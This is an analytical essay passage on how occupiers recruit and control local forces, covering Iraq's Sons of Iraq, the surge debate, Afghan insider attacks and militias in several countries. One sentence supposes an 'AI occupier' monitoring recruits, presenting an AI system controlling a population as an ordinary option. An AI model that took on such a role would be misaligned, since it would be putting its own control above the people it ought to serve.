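France recruited some captured FLN fighters, but most harkis were villagers who had never fought against it. In Iraq, by contrast, many of the men the United States recruited were former insurgents. By 2008 it was paying about 100,000 men to guard their own neighbourhoods, and many had been attacking American patrols a year or two earlier, often under the same leaders.

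### Why Sunni tribes turned on al-Qaeda

Sunni Arabs, about a fifth of Iraq's people, had dominated the Iraqi state for generations. The 2003 invasion ended that, and tens of thousands of soldiers lost their jobs when the Americans dissolved the army in May. Many Sunnis joined the insurgency out of anger or fear of the Shiite majority. The jihadist group Al-Qaeda in Iraq fought beside them. By some estimates it had fewer than 1,300 foreign fighters, but it supplied expertise and carried out most of the mass-casualty suicide bombings.

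It also expected payment. Mark Wilbanks, an American officer, interviewed participants on both sides for an account that the Middle East Forum published in 2010. It describes how al-Qaeda forced its way into the tribes' smuggling routes and tried to force marriages with tribal women to gain kinship ties. In Fallujah in March 2007, al-Qaeda men murdered a city council official's 12-year-old nephew in the main street. A Marine colonel told Wilbanks that the city stopped listening to al-Qaeda after that.

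Musings on Iraq (2008), a blog by analyst Joel Wing, describes a split between nationalist insurgents and al-Qaeda over the December 2005 election. Two months later al-Qaeda bombed a Shiite shrine at Samarra, and Shiite militias retaliated by driving Sunnis out of much of central Iraq. Nationalist insurgents now faced the Americans, the government, the militias and, increasingly, al-Qaeda.

Of these enemies, the Americans were the easiest to deal with, partly because everyone expected them to leave. They also did not interfere with the tribes' customs or traditional sources of income, while al-Qaeda meant to stay and impose its version of Islamic law. Algerians had left French service as withdrawal approached, but in Iraq the prospect of withdrawal at first made it easier to join the occupier, because the tribes wanted an ally for only a few years.

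### How the Awakening formed

Sunnis in Anbar, the desert province west of Baghdad, had tried to change sides at least four times before, according to *Testing the Surge* (Biddle, Friedman and Shapiro, 2012). In early 2004 the Albu Nimr tribe offered men for local defence, but the Americans could spare only a dozen special forces soldiers, and al-Qaeda killed or scattered the recruits. In 2005 tribesmen around the border town of al-Qaim formed the Hamza Brigade. They asked for American help, got little and had lost the town by September. Some of them joined the Desert Protectors, which American special forces set up that autumn, but about a third of the group resigned when the coalition wanted them to serve away from home.

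The fourth attempt, the Anbar People's Council, looked most like the later movement, with a broad following and many former insurgents. In January 2006 al-Qaeda bombed one of the council's police recruiting drives and killed seventy people. By the end of that month it had also killed almost half of the founding elders, and the council had disbanded.

In August 2006 Colonel Sean MacFarland, the new American commander in Ramadi, Anbar's capital, met Sheikh Abd al-Sattar Abu Risha, who had just denounced al-Qaeda and offered to support the Americans. MacFarland was one of the few commanders already stationing small units among the population, so he could protect the sheikh's tribesmen. By November Sattar had sent about 1,500 recruits to the Ramadi police, according to the Middle East Forum. Only forty men had signed up before. People called the movement the Anbar Awakening, or Sahwa in Arabic.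 Monthly attacks in the province fell from about 1,350 in October 2006 to just over 200 in August 2007.

In January 2007 President George W. Bush announced the surge, which sent about 30,000 more American soldiers to Iraq. General David Petraeus, the new commander there, moved troops out of large bases into small posts and told them to protect civilians directly. In June the Americans began to copy the Anbar arrangement in other provinces, using a fund that commanders could spend on urgent local projects.

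### A hundred thousand men on contract

*Sons of Iraq Program* (2011), a US audit by the Special Inspector General for Iraq Reconstruction (SIGIR), sets out the terms. Commanders signed contracts with sheikhs and other local leaders to provide guards for checkpoints, buildings and parts of neighbourhoods. Each member had to be local, pledge loyalty and enter his details in a biometric database. Members could operate only defensively and within their own sector. The Americans were not allowed to arm them, though according to the Middle East Forum, many bought weapons with coalition money. Members were usually paid 300 dollars a month.

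Members often went beyond guard duty. One American platoon leader recalled that he could not have kept members out of an assault because they had just lost friends. The model also spread to a few Shiites. In al-Jihad, a Baghdad suburb loyal to the cleric Muqtada al-Sadr, local leaders wanted the wages but could not be seen dealing with Americans. They let an Iraqi official know that they would accept an arrangement if they could deny knowing about it.

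Counts of the force differ. Biddle and colleagues give 100,000 members by the end of 2007, while the Middle East Forum gives about 80,000 in early 2008. By the summer of 2008 the American register listed almost 100,000 people in nine provinces, under 779 agreements.

SIGIR put the program's cost at about 370 million dollars, enough to pay 100,000 men 300 dollars a month for about a year. The program was the largest single use of the commanders' fund in Iraq, at about a tenth of the total, according to SIGIR's *Report January 2011* (2011). Petraeus told the Senate that the army saved more in vehicles no longer lost to bombs than it spent on the contracts.

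The auditors could not determine what the money had bought. They examined 98 contract files, choosing the most valuable from each command and year. Only one contained any evidence that the men had done the work. In 35 of the files, officers had paid out the full estimated sum. One contract covered 345 men for four months, and the officer paid 82,800 dollars each month, with no deduction for missed shifts. When a brigade made each man sign for his wages, only 454 of the 545 on its books turned up. Only five files had the form that showed what the paying officer had done with the cash. An army captain pleaded guilty to stealing about 690,000 dollars, most of it from this programme.

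Commanders told the auditors that leaders commonly kept part of their men's pay, and one thought that some of it had probably gone to insurgents as protection money. The Long War Journal (2008) reported that American soldiers in Tarmiyah, north of Baghdad, went out every night to see whether members were at their checkpoints. Officers seldom recorded the results of such checks in the files.

SIGIR treated the agreements as contracts for guards, but suspected that commanders also used them to stop armed men from shooting at their soldiers. If that was a commander's main aim, a missed shift mattered little, and it could make sense to pay the leader who could keep the men quiet. The payments brought calm quickly, but they left the men dependent on their leader for their wages, as they had been when they were insurgents.

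### Was it the surge or the Awakening?

Violence fell steeply in the second half of 2007. American military deaths dropped from 126 in May to 23 in December. Biddle and colleagues tested four explanations for the decline, using coalition headquarters' records of 193,264 violent incidents from 2004 to 2008 and 70 interviews with coalition officers.

Much of the violence had been in Anbar, which is almost entirely Sunni. This counts against the explanation that the fighting subsided because Sunnis and Shiites had finished driving each other out of mixed areas and had nothing left to fight over. The officers also described the Mahdi Army, al-Sadr's militia, using each Baghdad neighbourhood it captured as a base for attacking the next, including neighbourhoods that had always been Sunni. When the fighting subsided, the militia had still not captured about half of the Sunni centre of west Baghdad.

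A second account credits the Awakening alone for the drop in violence. Biddle and colleagues argue against it by pointing to the four earlier attempts, at least three of which failed because the recruits could not withstand al-Qaeda's counterattacks. A third account credits the surge alone, but Iraqi and foreign forces already numbered about 478,000, so the surge and new Iraqi units together added less than 15 per cent.

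They argue for a fourth explanation, that the surge and the Awakening were both necessary and neither was sufficient alone. To test it, they took 38 areas where they knew when the Sons of Iraq had started work and compared how fast violence changed in the three months before and the three months after. The table gives the average monthly change in violence, in percentage points of the level in each area's worst month.

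| Areas | Number | Areas where the trend improved | Change per month before | Change per month after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 38 | 24 | −2.5 | −5.8 |
| Baghdad and Anbar | 24 | 17 | −1.9 | −7.0 |
| Violence above half its peak | 15 | 14 | +6.9 | −10.9 |
| Violence still rising | 19 | 19 | +7.1 | −9.8 |

The reinforcements were in Iraq for about seventeen months, from February 2007 to July 2008. In that time, violence in an area at its peak would have fallen by about 42 points at a rate of 2.5 points a month, and almost to nothing at 5.8 points a month. Biddle and colleagues conclude that without the Sons of Iraq, violence at the end of the surge would still have been near its mid-2006 level, and American voters would probably not have put up with three more years of such fighting.

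The last two rows deserve the least weight, even though they look the most impressive. Violence near its peak or still climbing is more likely to fall next, and almost all of Iraq became calmer within the year.

### Names in return for protection

Former insurgents knew who their old comrades were, where they slept and where they had buried their bombs. In June 2007 members of the Sons of Iraq in Diyala province showed American troops the locations of 261 bombs. Former insurgents could also tell a patrol who was guilty, whereas neighbours could usually tell it only who was harmless. This information let the Americans strike the remaining fighters far more accurately, which gave those fighters a reason to seek a deal as well.

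In return, recruits needed protection. Al-Qaeda attacked them in at least a dozen of the places the officers described, and killed Sattar with a bomb in September 2007. Colonel Richard Welch, who worked with the tribes around Baghdad, told Wilbanks about a call from Sheikh Ali Hatem of the large Dulaym tribe. Al-Qaeda had overrun a village north of the city, and the sheikh's men were about to retake it, but they feared American helicopters would mistake them for the enemy. Welch stayed on the line while his deputy ran to find the duty commander. The pilots, who had been ready to fire, covered the sheikh's attack instead.

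Information and force each make the other more effective here, as in the model by Berman, Shapiro and Felter. Shapiro also worked on the study by Biddle and colleagues, which gives less credit to reconstruction spending. In a summary for Harvard's Belfer Center, Biddle and colleagues write that aid probably helped at the margin and that the decisive American contribution was combat power. Sunni insurgents in 2007 had little need of aid, such as a new clinic, to persuade them to inform on men who were trying to kill them.

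Many members also wanted protection from the Iraqi government. Their leaders asked American commanders to keep the mostly Shiite army and police out of their areas, and the commanders often agreed. The recruits had agreed to work with the American army, but most had not accepted the government in Baghdad.

### Objections

In *Assessing the Synergy Thesis in Iraq* (2013), Hagan, Kaiser and colleagues pointed out that all 38 areas had Sons of Iraq, so the test had no comparison group. They also looked at the monthly figures behind the averages. In eight of the 24 areas counted as supporting the theory, violence was already falling when the recruits started work and did not drop sharply soon afterwards. In Mansour, in west Baghdad, violence was higher afterwards and fell only months later. Without those eight, 16 of the 38 areas (42 per cent) support the theory.

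Hagan and colleagues give more credit to al-Sadr, who declared a ceasefire at the end of August 2007. Iraqi deaths then fell from 2,390 in August to 1,287 in September. Just before the ceasefire, 24 per cent of Iraqis surveyed said security in their neighbourhood had improved over the past six months. In the next survey, in March 2008, 46 per cent did. Biddle and colleagues attribute the ceasefire to the Awakening, because Shiites needed the militia less once the Sunni insurgents had stopped fighting. Other observers trace it to a battle between Shiite factions at Karbala that week. Both could be true, and the coalition's incident log doesn't record al-Sadr's reasons.

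Minkov and Tikuisis (2017), in *Revisiting the 2007 Surge in Iraq*, found from the coalition's own data that violence had generally peaked before the surge. They think several trends had shifted the momentum by autumn 2006, and they call the surge "an unnecessary gambit". Joel Wing's *Critique of "Testing The Surge"* (2012) made a similar point using deaths instead of attacks. Deaths averaged 2,922 a month in the last quarter of 2006. Wing's figures for 2007 are also monthly averages, and the last column was calculated from them.

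| Quarter of 2007 | Attacks per month | Iraqi deaths per month | Change in deaths from previous quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,815 | 2,719 | −7% |
| Second | 2,526 | 2,480 | −9% |
| Third | 2,254 | 2,098 | −15% |
| Fourth | 2,595 | 1,082 | −48% |

Deaths began to fall before most of the new troops arrived, so the surge cannot have started the decline. But the fall was slow until the autumn of 2007, when both the Sons of Iraq and the ceasefire were in place. Biddle and colleagues set out to explain why violence fell so fast, which the earlier peak in deaths does not explain. Attack counts are less useful evidence, because troops who move into small posts among the population give insurgents more targets.

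Wing also rejects their picture of Baghdad. In his view the Mahdi Army was a loose collection of local gangs with no plan to take the whole city, and a gang might stop after seizing a few streets. He thinks the Shiites had largely won by mid-2007, and that many Sunnis turned to the Americans because they saw this. His argument explains why so many Sunnis were willing to change sides, but not how they survived al-Qaeda's revenge. Wing accepts that the Awakening would probably have failed without American backing.

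The need for additional soldiers is the weakest part of the theory. Jon Lindsay and Austin Long, who had both worked in Anbar, objected in the same 2013 correspondence that the province turned before the surge, with American firepower, communications and money but no reinforcements. Biddle and colleagues replied that Anbar already had five times as many troops per head as Baghdad. They conceded that their data cannot separate the effect of more troops from the effects of the new tactics or the decision to back former enemies. The evidence that recruits needed protection is strong, though it comes mostly from American officers, but the number of soldiers required to protect them is unsettled.

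### The handover to Baghdad

The Iraqi government had never wanted this force. Many Shiites in and around it believed that al-Qaeda had returned in disguise to surround the capital. American officers kept showing ministers slides about the movement's successes, but the ministers did not believe them. In December 2007 General Raymond Odierno also presented a list of members' misconduct, and Prime Minister Nuri al-Maliki agreed to take over the programme. The government also suspected the force's leaders of inflating their numbers to collect more wages, and American files suggest that they often did.

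Sectarianism was only part of the reason for the suspicion, since any government would hesitate to keep tens of thousands of armed men who had recently been fighting it and who still followed their own commanders. But members now faced a harder version of the harkis' commitment problem, because the Americans had made the promises and a government that distrusted the recruits had to keep them. "The government will not abandon these people," an Iraqi general said in *U.S. troops transitioning 'Sons of Iraq' to local control*, an article published by the U.S. Army.

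The Iraqi government took charge of 51,135 members in Baghdad from October 2008 and of the rest by April 2009. It promised jobs to 95,120 people, a fifth of them in the security forces and the others in civilian ministries, and planned to place them all by the end of 2009. By December 2010 it had placed 39,224, according to SIGIR. It had offered no jobs for a year, during which it first kept the men at their posts to guard the March 2010 elections and then spent months forming a new government.

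Nearly all the jobs went to people in Baghdad, where 74 per cent of members received one. In the other eight provinces, the government placed 1,944 of about 43,000 members, or under 5 per cent. Six provinces had no placements. They included Anbar, where most recruits had already joined the police or army, but also Ninewa, around Mosul, and Tameem, around Kirkuk. Many of the jobs were for cleaners and drivers, and former fighters complained about "pushing brooms". In Baghdad, 81 per cent of members had not gone beyond middle school, which ruled them out of better posts.

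Between October 2008 and December 2010, the government paid members still at their checkpoints on time only 42 per cent of the time. In June 2010 some members in Anbar and Kirkuk walked off their posts. On-time payment rose to 75 per cent in the last four months of 2010. The government also paid members in person, which reduced the leaders' control over the money, but the sheikhs began collecting their share a few steps from the pay table.

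Besides late pay, leaders risked arrest by the Iraqi government. Sa'ad Ghafuri, known as Abu Abed, had driven al-Qaeda out of several Baghdad neighbourhoods, and Petraeus had visited him in his office. Colonel Welch later phoned to warn him that the government had issued a warrant for his arrest, and Abu Abed fled to Jordan. In March 2009 Iraqi forces arrested Adil al-Mashhadani, who led the movement in the Fadhil district of Baghdad, on charges that included murder and extortion. His men fought the Iraqi army in the streets, and American troops supported the army.

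The last American troops left in December 2011, and within days the Iraqi government issued an arrest warrant for the Sunni vice-president. A year later Sunnis in Anbar began mass protests against arrests and exclusion. Maliki's government raised the wages of the remaining members, but at the end of 2013 it sent troops to clear the protest camp in Ramadi. Days later the Islamic State, which had grown out of al-Qaeda in Iraq and had been killing Awakening members for years, seized Fallujah.

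The tribes split. Sattar's brother Ahmed Abu Risha sided with the government against the Islamic State, while Ali Hatem, whose call had once stopped American helicopters from firing on his men, led tribesmen against Maliki's army. The broken promises do not fully explain the Islamic State's return, because it had also gained a base and weapons from the war in Syria. But when the Islamic State took Mosul in June 2014, the government had few Sunni allies left there to warn it or fight for it.

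## How occupiers lose control of local forces

An American officer who paid an Iraqi sheikh for guards wanted a road without bombs on it. The sheikh usually wanted that too, but he also wanted to keep part of the wages, find work for his relatives and stay on terms with whoever would govern after the Americans left. The officer might drive down the road once a day, and could not see what the guards did the rest of the time. Economists call this a principal–agent problem, in which one party (the principal) engages another (the agent) to act for it, but the two want different things and the principal cannot see all that the agent does. The problem is severe for occupiers because they hire local people for knowledge they lack, which leaves them poorly placed to check the work.

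### When rewards and punishments work

Suppose an occupier pays a militia leader 4,000 dollars a month, and he could make another 1,000 by charging lorries an illegal toll. If the occupier finds out, it stops a month's pay. Let $q$ be the chance that it finds out, $L$ what he then loses and $x$ what the toll brings in. He has no reason to set up the toll while

$$qL > x$$

Suppose a militiaman loses a month's pay, 4,000 dollars, if the occupier catches him collecting a toll. If it catches him one month in five, his expected loss is 800 dollars a month and the toll is worth the risk. If it catches him one month in three, his expected loss is about 1,330 dollars, which is more than the toll brings in. The occupier could also keep the same inspectors and threaten to stop two months' pay, which would raise his expected loss to 1,600 dollars.

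The recruit also has to believe the threat of punishment, and the more an occupier needs him, the less it can punish him. If it has nobody else to guard the road, it may discover the toll, complain and keep paying him, in which case $L$ is close to zero however good the inspectors are.

*Proxy Wars* (Berman and Lake, 2019) examines nine cases in which a stronger state worked through a local partner, from Nazi-occupied Denmark to Afghanistan. Partners usually complied when the stronger state fitted its rewards and punishments to their domestic politics. When the threat to the stronger state grew, it increased those rewards and punishments, and the partner worked harder. If their interests differed too much, the stronger state had to do the job itself or admit that indirect control would not work.

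"Proxies cheat," said Berman (2021) in *Book Talk*, an interview about the findings. Some of America's partners used their training and equipment to chase political opponents and then went back to barracks. In six of the nine cases, the stronger state noticed the cheating, tightened incentives and monitoring, and got compliance. Berman thinks powerful states start out too trusting. American officials tended to believe Maliki's promise of a government that would include Sunnis, and gave aid without conditions. The stronger state can also be at fault. In Yemen, by Berman's account, an ally who was trying to do what Washington asked gave up because the signals kept changing.

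Six out of nine is encouraging, but nine chosen cases can't give a success rate for occupiers in general. A government is also easier to supervise than several hundred sheikhs with separate contracts, because it has a budget to lose and a capital where someone can watch it. The gains can also disappear quickly. Berman notes that monitoring and leverage decline when troops leave. In the example, if the chance of catching the militia leader and the pay the occupier can withhold both fall by half, the leader's expected loss falls to a quarter of what it was.

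### Insider attacks in Afghanistan

All this assumes that the recruit wants to keep his job and stay alive, but some Afghan soldiers and policemen were prepared to lose both. The American-led coalition in Afghanistan was training a large local army and police force so that its own troops could leave, and from 2011 the trainees shot their trainers much more often. Long War Journal's *Green-on-blue attacks in Afghanistan* (2012), a tally updated until 2017, gives these figures.

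| Year | Attacks | Coalition deaths | Share of all coalition deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 5 | 12 | 2% |
| 2010 | 5 | 16 | 2% |
| 2011 | 16 | 35 | 6% |
| 2012 | 44 | 61 | 15% |
| 2013 | 13 | 14 | 10% |
| 2014 | 4 | 4 | 6% |

The American inspector general for Afghan reconstruction counted 46 insider attacks in 2012 and attributed 15 per cent of American casualties from hostile action to them, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Report confirms high toll from Afghan insider attacks in 2012*. The worst month was probably August 2012, when insiders killed 15 of the 53 coalition soldiers who died, according to CSIS's *Green on Blue Attacks Are Only a Small Part of the Problem*. Counts of attacks are too low because the coalition classified the total and seldom reported attacks that killed nobody. Afghans suffered more than foreigners. Modern War Institute's *Dress Like Allies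 Kill Like Enemies* (2017) puts the toll since 2007 at 157 or more coalition personnel and 557 or more members of the Afghan forces.

The Afghan army and police had about 350,000 members by late 2012, so there was roughly one insider attack for every 8,000 of them. Nearly all of them were therefore harmless to the coalition, but it had to treat each one as a possible killer.

Commanders could not agree on what drove Afghan insider attacks. NATO first blamed cultural differences and personal quarrels for about 90 per cent of them. In May 2012 General John Allen, who commanded the coalition, attributed about half to Taliban infiltrators, and in August about a quarter to infiltration or coercion. Investigators then reviewed 79 attacks from May 2007 to September 2012. According to The Independent's *US military blames many Afghan insider attacks on personal causes*, they attributed 38 per cent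 to personal motives, 14 per cent to co-option, in which insurgents win over a man already serving, and only 6 per cent to suspected infiltrators, who had joined in order to attack. The cause of another 38 per cent was unknown or still under investigation.

Some Afghan attacks on coalition partners followed disputes, while others appear to have been planned. In October 2013 an Afghan soldier opened fire after coalition troops tried to take back a laptop he had confiscated. In October 2012 a man who had worked for Afghan intelligence for eight years moved his wife and children to Pakistan, then blew himself up beside American visitors the following week. The Taliban claimed nearly every attack, so their claims don't help tell the cases apart. The Long War Journal thought that NATO understated the Taliban's part, since attacks rose just after President Obama announced that American troops would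 start leaving. It suggested that some men killed a foreigner to win favour with the Taliban, whom they expected to take over the country. Algerian harkis who deserted the French with their rifles in early 1962 had made a similar calculation.

The attacks did more damage to the mission than the deaths alone. "We are not willing to be murdered for it," Allen said of the campaign. In September 2012 the coalition temporarily restricted joint operations by small units. Soldiers who keep away from their trainees learn less about what they are doing, so a few dozen killers made the other 350,000 men harder to supervise. A Taliban spokesman boasted that month, correctly, of having created mistrust among the enemy.

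### Feuds and predation

Local recruits may want to hurt their neighbours even if they have no wish to hurt the occupier. American special forces set up the Afghan Local Police in 2010 to guard villages that the army and national police could not reach. Village elders nominated the men, who served close to home. American officials credited the force with improving security in Kandahar and Zabul provinces, and by late 2012 they thought the insurgents were increasingly worried about it. But the elders belonged to particular families and factions, and where one faction supplied most of the men, it gained official weapons and the power to arrest its rivals. Human rights investigators recorded killings, beatings, illegal taxes and seizures of land by some units.

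The Local Police also attacked coalition troops disproportionately often. They made up about one in twenty of the pro-government Afghan forces, but carried out four of the 20 insider attacks that the Long War Journal lists between 17 August 2012 and 7 April 2013, killing six soldiers. In the last of the four, policemen fired on an American outpost after its soldiers tried to arrest a Taliban commander who was visiting the police. Four attacks are too few to prove much, and these policemen worked unusually closely with small American teams, which gave them more opportunities to attack.

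The fullest record of how such forces behave unsupervised comes from the governments of Iraq and Sudan. In *Militias as a tool for Encouraging Ethnic Defection*, Voller used captured files from Ba'thist Iraq, which fought Kurdish insurgents until 1991, and intelligence reports from Sudan's first civil war (1955–72). Both governments raised militias from the people the insurgents claimed to represent. Voller calls these defector militias, though many members had never been insurgents.

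Iraqi officers reported that Kurdish militiamen handed their weapons to the insurgents, or lent them identity cards so they could travel. Commanders hid army deserters for a bribe. Around Mosul, militiamen pillaged Arab villages loyal to the government. In southern Sudan, members of the National Guard extorted cattle from villagers, including their own kin, and passed equipment to the insurgents for money or out of sympathy. In 1967 the army refused a proposal to replace soldiers with militiamen in the Maridi district. Its representative said it appreciated what they did but did "not entirely trust them".

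The Iraqi and Sudanese governments knew all this and kept recruiting. Voller argues that they wanted the quarrels. An Iraqi intelligence officer recommended forming a squad in the Khalifan district because, whatever its quality, it would start clashes between its tribe and a tribe on the insurgents' side. The Sudanese authorities armed the Toposa and told their chiefs to attack neighbouring peoples they suspected of supporting the insurgents. If Voller is right, some of what looks like loss of control was intended. That explanation fits the Khalifan and Toposa cases well, but it hardly accounts for the pillaging of loyal villages or the guns that reached the insurgents.

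### Militias that outlast their purpose

An occupier or government that finds its militia useless, or no longer needs it, may be unable to get rid of it. Ahram (2015), in *Pro-Government Militias and the Repertoires of Illicit State Violence*, used data on 331 such groups in 88 countries between 1981 and 2007 to ask what predicts whether a country has an active militia in a given year. Having one the year before multiplied the odds by about 28. A country with a 5 per cent chance of militia activity after a year without militias would therefore have about a 60 per cent chance after a year with them. Civil war multiplied the odds by about eight. Internal conflict occurred in 17 per cent of the country-years in the data, and 44 per cent of militia activity took place in country-years without it.

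Ahram concludes that states get used to sharing the use of force with armed groups and find it hard to stop. Changes of leader or regime made little difference. The figure of 28 exaggerates the force of habit, however, because lasting conditions that encourage militias and that Ahram could not measure, such as bad roads or a corrupt police force, also make one year resemble the next. The data also track countries rather than individual groups, so one group may have dissolved while another formed. Most of these governments were ruling their own citizens, whereas an occupier can leave behind the forces it created, as the Americans did with the Sons of Iraq.

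Voller objects that the Iraqi and Sudanese governments constantly debated the value of their militias and could dissolve a unit when they chose. The Iraqi government did so near Mosul in 1970, only two years after taking power. But Sadiq al-Mahdi, Sudan's prime minister, announced in 1966 that he would abolish the southern militias, and they still existed when the war ended in 1972. Getting rid of one disloyal commander seems to be much easier than giving up the militia system.

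The Colombian government lost control of militias that its own army had helped create. In the late 1970s and early 1980s the army encouraged ranchers and landowners to raise armed groups against left-wing guerrillas. Dasgupta, in *Paramilitary Groups*, describes a 1982 meeting in Puerto Boyacá where the army passed round a hat to pay for the first of these groups. That year a new president, Belisario Betancur, offered the guerrillas an amnesty and opened talks, which led to a legal left-wing party, the Unión Patriótica. The militias, by then drawing on drug money, murdered many of its candidates, including one who was running for president. They kept fighting the enemy the army had given them after the government wanted to stop, and because the government no longer paid them, it could not punish them by withholding pay.

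### Knowledge against control

Which recruits are worth this risk depends on where the occupier wants to use them. In *When the Strong Weaponize the Weak*, published by Sustainable Security, the political scientist Yelena Biberman compares former insurgents and violent criminals with ordinary villagers. Former insurgents know the enemy's network, fight well and move fast, but these strengths can also make them very dangerous to a government that loses control of them. Villagers can guard a bridge and identify strangers, but they are bad at hunting people down. A research project at the European University Institute calls the general problem the "competence-control tradeoff". It also affects governments that work through companies or charities.

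Biberman predicts whom a state will use from who holds the ground.

| Who holds the area | Former insurgents | Village defenders |
|---|---|---|
| The government | Little need for them | Left over from earlier fighting, if present |
| The insurgents | Only inside special units of the army or police | Helpless, and likely to lose their weapons or change sides |
| Both, in competition | Used to find and kill insurgents | Used to guard villages and roads |
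| Neither, and nobody is yet competing | Little need for them | Used to keep insurgents out |

India followed roughly this pattern in Kashmir. It used former insurgents in contested districts and also in insurgent-held ones, where they served under an elite army force, the Rashtriya Rifles. In the mountains of Jammu, where the insurgency had little presence, it armed village defence committees. Officials said there were 6,000 village volunteers, but a Kashmiri journalist told Biberman the number was nearer 23,000.

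The villagers also did harm. India armed mostly Hindus and some Sikhs in a mixed region, and outbreaks of communal violence, looting, abduction and rape followed. The former insurgents left a lasting hatred of the Indian government. So village defenders are "easier to control" mainly in the sense that they are less able to defeat the army that armed them, which does not protect their neighbours.

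An occupier might try to escape the trade-off by recruiting only moderate insurgents. Outsiders probably cannot do this, according to Good Authority, because people usually discover who was a moderate only after he has made a deal. The occupier might also keep the recruit so dependent that he dare not disobey. But David Lake argues, as summarised in Texas National Security Review's *Book Review Roundtable*, that the more a partner depends on his sponsor, the less able and willing he is to make the local deals needed for political success. Robinson's colonial go-between lost his value in much the same way when the Europeans asked too much of him.

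### Recruit, withdraw, renegotiate

Sunil Dasgupta thinks that successful governments usually stumble on a rough sequence for handling these risks. They arm some local people openly, even knowing that some of the weapons will reach the insurgents, because they learn who resists the insurgents and who hands over the weapons. Then they pull back and let the two sides fight. If the militia is losing, the army returns, strengthens it and pulls back again. If the insurgents are losing, the government offers them peace and renegotiates with the militia, which it absorbs into the police, stops funding or disarms.

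Dasgupta argues that withdrawing and leaving the recruits to face the insurgents alone makes them loyal. The insurgents attack them, they take revenge, and neither side can then easily make peace with the other. In Algeria in the 1990s, a military-backed government armed village groups called Patriots against Islamist insurgents south of Algiers. The insurgents massacred whole families and villages, and the army largely stood by. The survivors then fought so hard that they helped to isolate the most radical insurgent group, while a more moderate one declared a ceasefire in 1997. In the Indian state of Punjab, the police chief K.P.S. Gill armed village committees from 1992 and gave their members sweeping police powers. Insurgents attacked them and their families. Gill left them alone for less time than the Algerians had, and soon took many members and their sons into the state police. Colombia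 failed at the last step of this process, which Dasgupta says took about eighteen months in Iraq, Algeria and Punjab.

Four cases grouped into one pattern after the fact are weak evidence that the sequence works. The Iraqi case fits the pattern poorly, and Dasgupta concedes that nobody planned it. The strategy also depends on letting insurgents kill people the government has just persuaded to join its side, so it would be hard to repeat once potential recruits noticed.

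Dasgupta writes that militias are rarely the first to defect, and that the more independent ones seem the most loyal, probably because only people who truly hate the insurgents will risk revenge. This helps explain why so few armed harkis deserted before 1961, but not why they began to leave once France was negotiating, or why French policemen slackened when Germany started to lose. Hatred of the insurgents keeps a recruit loyal only while the occupier can still protect him from them.

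### What control costs

Occupiers have tried many ways to control their local recruits. The scholar Erica Gaston calls the American ones "control mechanisms". Every method either fails to prevent some kinds of disloyalty or makes the recruits less useful.

Vetting recruits is the most obvious safeguard. In 2012 the coalition introduced an eight-step check for Afghan recruits. The Afghan army added 300 intelligence specialists and planned to reinvestigate three-quarters of its men, more than 400 files per specialist. Afghan officials also began to spy on their own recruits, according to USIP (2012). As in a search for insurgents in a town, attackers are so rare that even a very good check flags mostly harmless people. Suppose that 50 of 350,000 men will one day attack, and that a check catches 45 of them and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of the others. It would flag about 3,500 harmless men,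 nearly 80 for every attacker it caught. Dismissing them all would send thousands of trained and resentful men home. A check at enlistment can also stop only those who already mean harm when they join, perhaps 6 per cent of the attackers, so it would have passed the intelligence officer with eight years' service.

Mixed units, in which the occupier's soldiers live and patrol with recruits, make it easier to see what the recruits do but expose those soldiers to attack. In 2012 American units had to name "guardian angels", soldiers who stood armed watch over comrades working with Afghans. Attacks by Afghan partners fell by about 70 per cent the next year, but foreign troops were leaving and handing over the fighting, so it is unclear how much the guards helped. Soldiers can't teach trainees while watching them for a drawn weapon. Mixing can also weaken the advantage of using local men. Voller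 reports Lyall's finding that in Chechnya, sweeps by Chechen units did better than sweeps by mixed ones. An AI occupier might watch recruits without exposing anyone to attack, though watching alone would not make its threats believable.

Some occupiers threaten militiamen's families to keep the men loyal. In Chechnya, the Russian side brutally punished militiamen who went back to the insurgents, along with their relatives, to deter others. Such a threat costs little and may hold a man whom pay cannot. But he can then no longer be said to serve by choice, and the threat works only while his family is within reach, which is presumably why the Afghan bomber moved his to Pakistan. Gill instead tied families to the state with wages, by offering police jobs to recruits' sons. This cost more and depended on the state staying and continuing to pay.

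An occupier can also limit what its recruits could do if they turned against it. In 1968, Sudan's interior minister warned the security services not to give militias weapons as good as those of the regular forces. Iraq kept its Kurdish battalions short of weapons, and its officers then complained that the battalions were unfit to fight. The battalions ended up guarding warehouses and raiding villages.

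Paying through commanders saves the most effort. The Iraqi government built battalions of about 500 men around a tribal leader, all from his tribe, and told its officers that the men should be loyal to him "much more" than to military law. Baghdad then had to watch, reward and frighten one man instead of 500. But this concentrates the risk. If each of 500 men has a 2 per cent chance of changing sides in a year, and each decides independently, the government should expect to lose about ten. If they all follow a commander who has a 2 per cent chance, the expected loss is still ten, but the government has a one-in-fifty chance of losing the whole battalion on the same day, with its weapons. Commanders also watch each other, so when one changes sides, the others have reason to do the same quickly.

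In March 1991, after Iraq's defeat in Kuwait, Kurdish parties launched an uprising. They had already quietly offered an amnesty to the commanders of Baghdad's Kurdish auxiliary battalions, and many of these commanders switched sides together, bringing their battalions with them. Within about two weeks, Baghdad had lost every large Kurdish town.

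## Why insurgents attack collaborators, and what the attacks achieve

In 1991, the Kurdish parties won over Baghdad's auxiliaries by promising to forgive them. Insurgents have more often killed collaborators, usually starting with those the government would find hardest to replace, such as village chiefs, militia commanders and well-placed informers. A killing removes someone with dangerous knowledge, but it is mainly meant to influence people who are still deciding whether to help the government. Whiteside (2014), a former American soldier whose unit had worked with the Awakening, argues in *War, Interrupted, Part I* that the Islamic State attacked the Sons of Iraq to punish men who had fought it, deter others from joining them and rebuild a following among Sunnis.

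### What a recruit weighs

A man whom an occupier asks to serve runs a risk whichever way he answers. Let $w$ be his monthly wage, $R$ the penalty he expects for refusing, $P$ the punishment he expects from the insurgents if he serves, and $S$ the social cost of serving, such as lost friends or a family's disgrace. Each expected penalty is its size multiplied by its chance, and all four are in dollars a month. He serves if

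$$w + R > P + S$$

This is the participation condition. An insurgent who attacks recruits is trying to raise $P$.

Data from Iraq give a rough estimate of $P$. In 2008, the worst year, media and morgue reports recorded 677 deaths among about 90,000 members of the Awakening (Whiteside 2016, *The Islamic State and the Return of Revolutionary Warfare*), or about 0.06 per cent a month. Suppose a member counted his own death as a loss of 50,000 dollars. The risk would then be equivalent to losing about 31 dollars a month, a tenth of his 300-dollar wage. The reports missed some deaths, but the true number would have to be nearly ten times higher for the risk to cancel out the whole wage.

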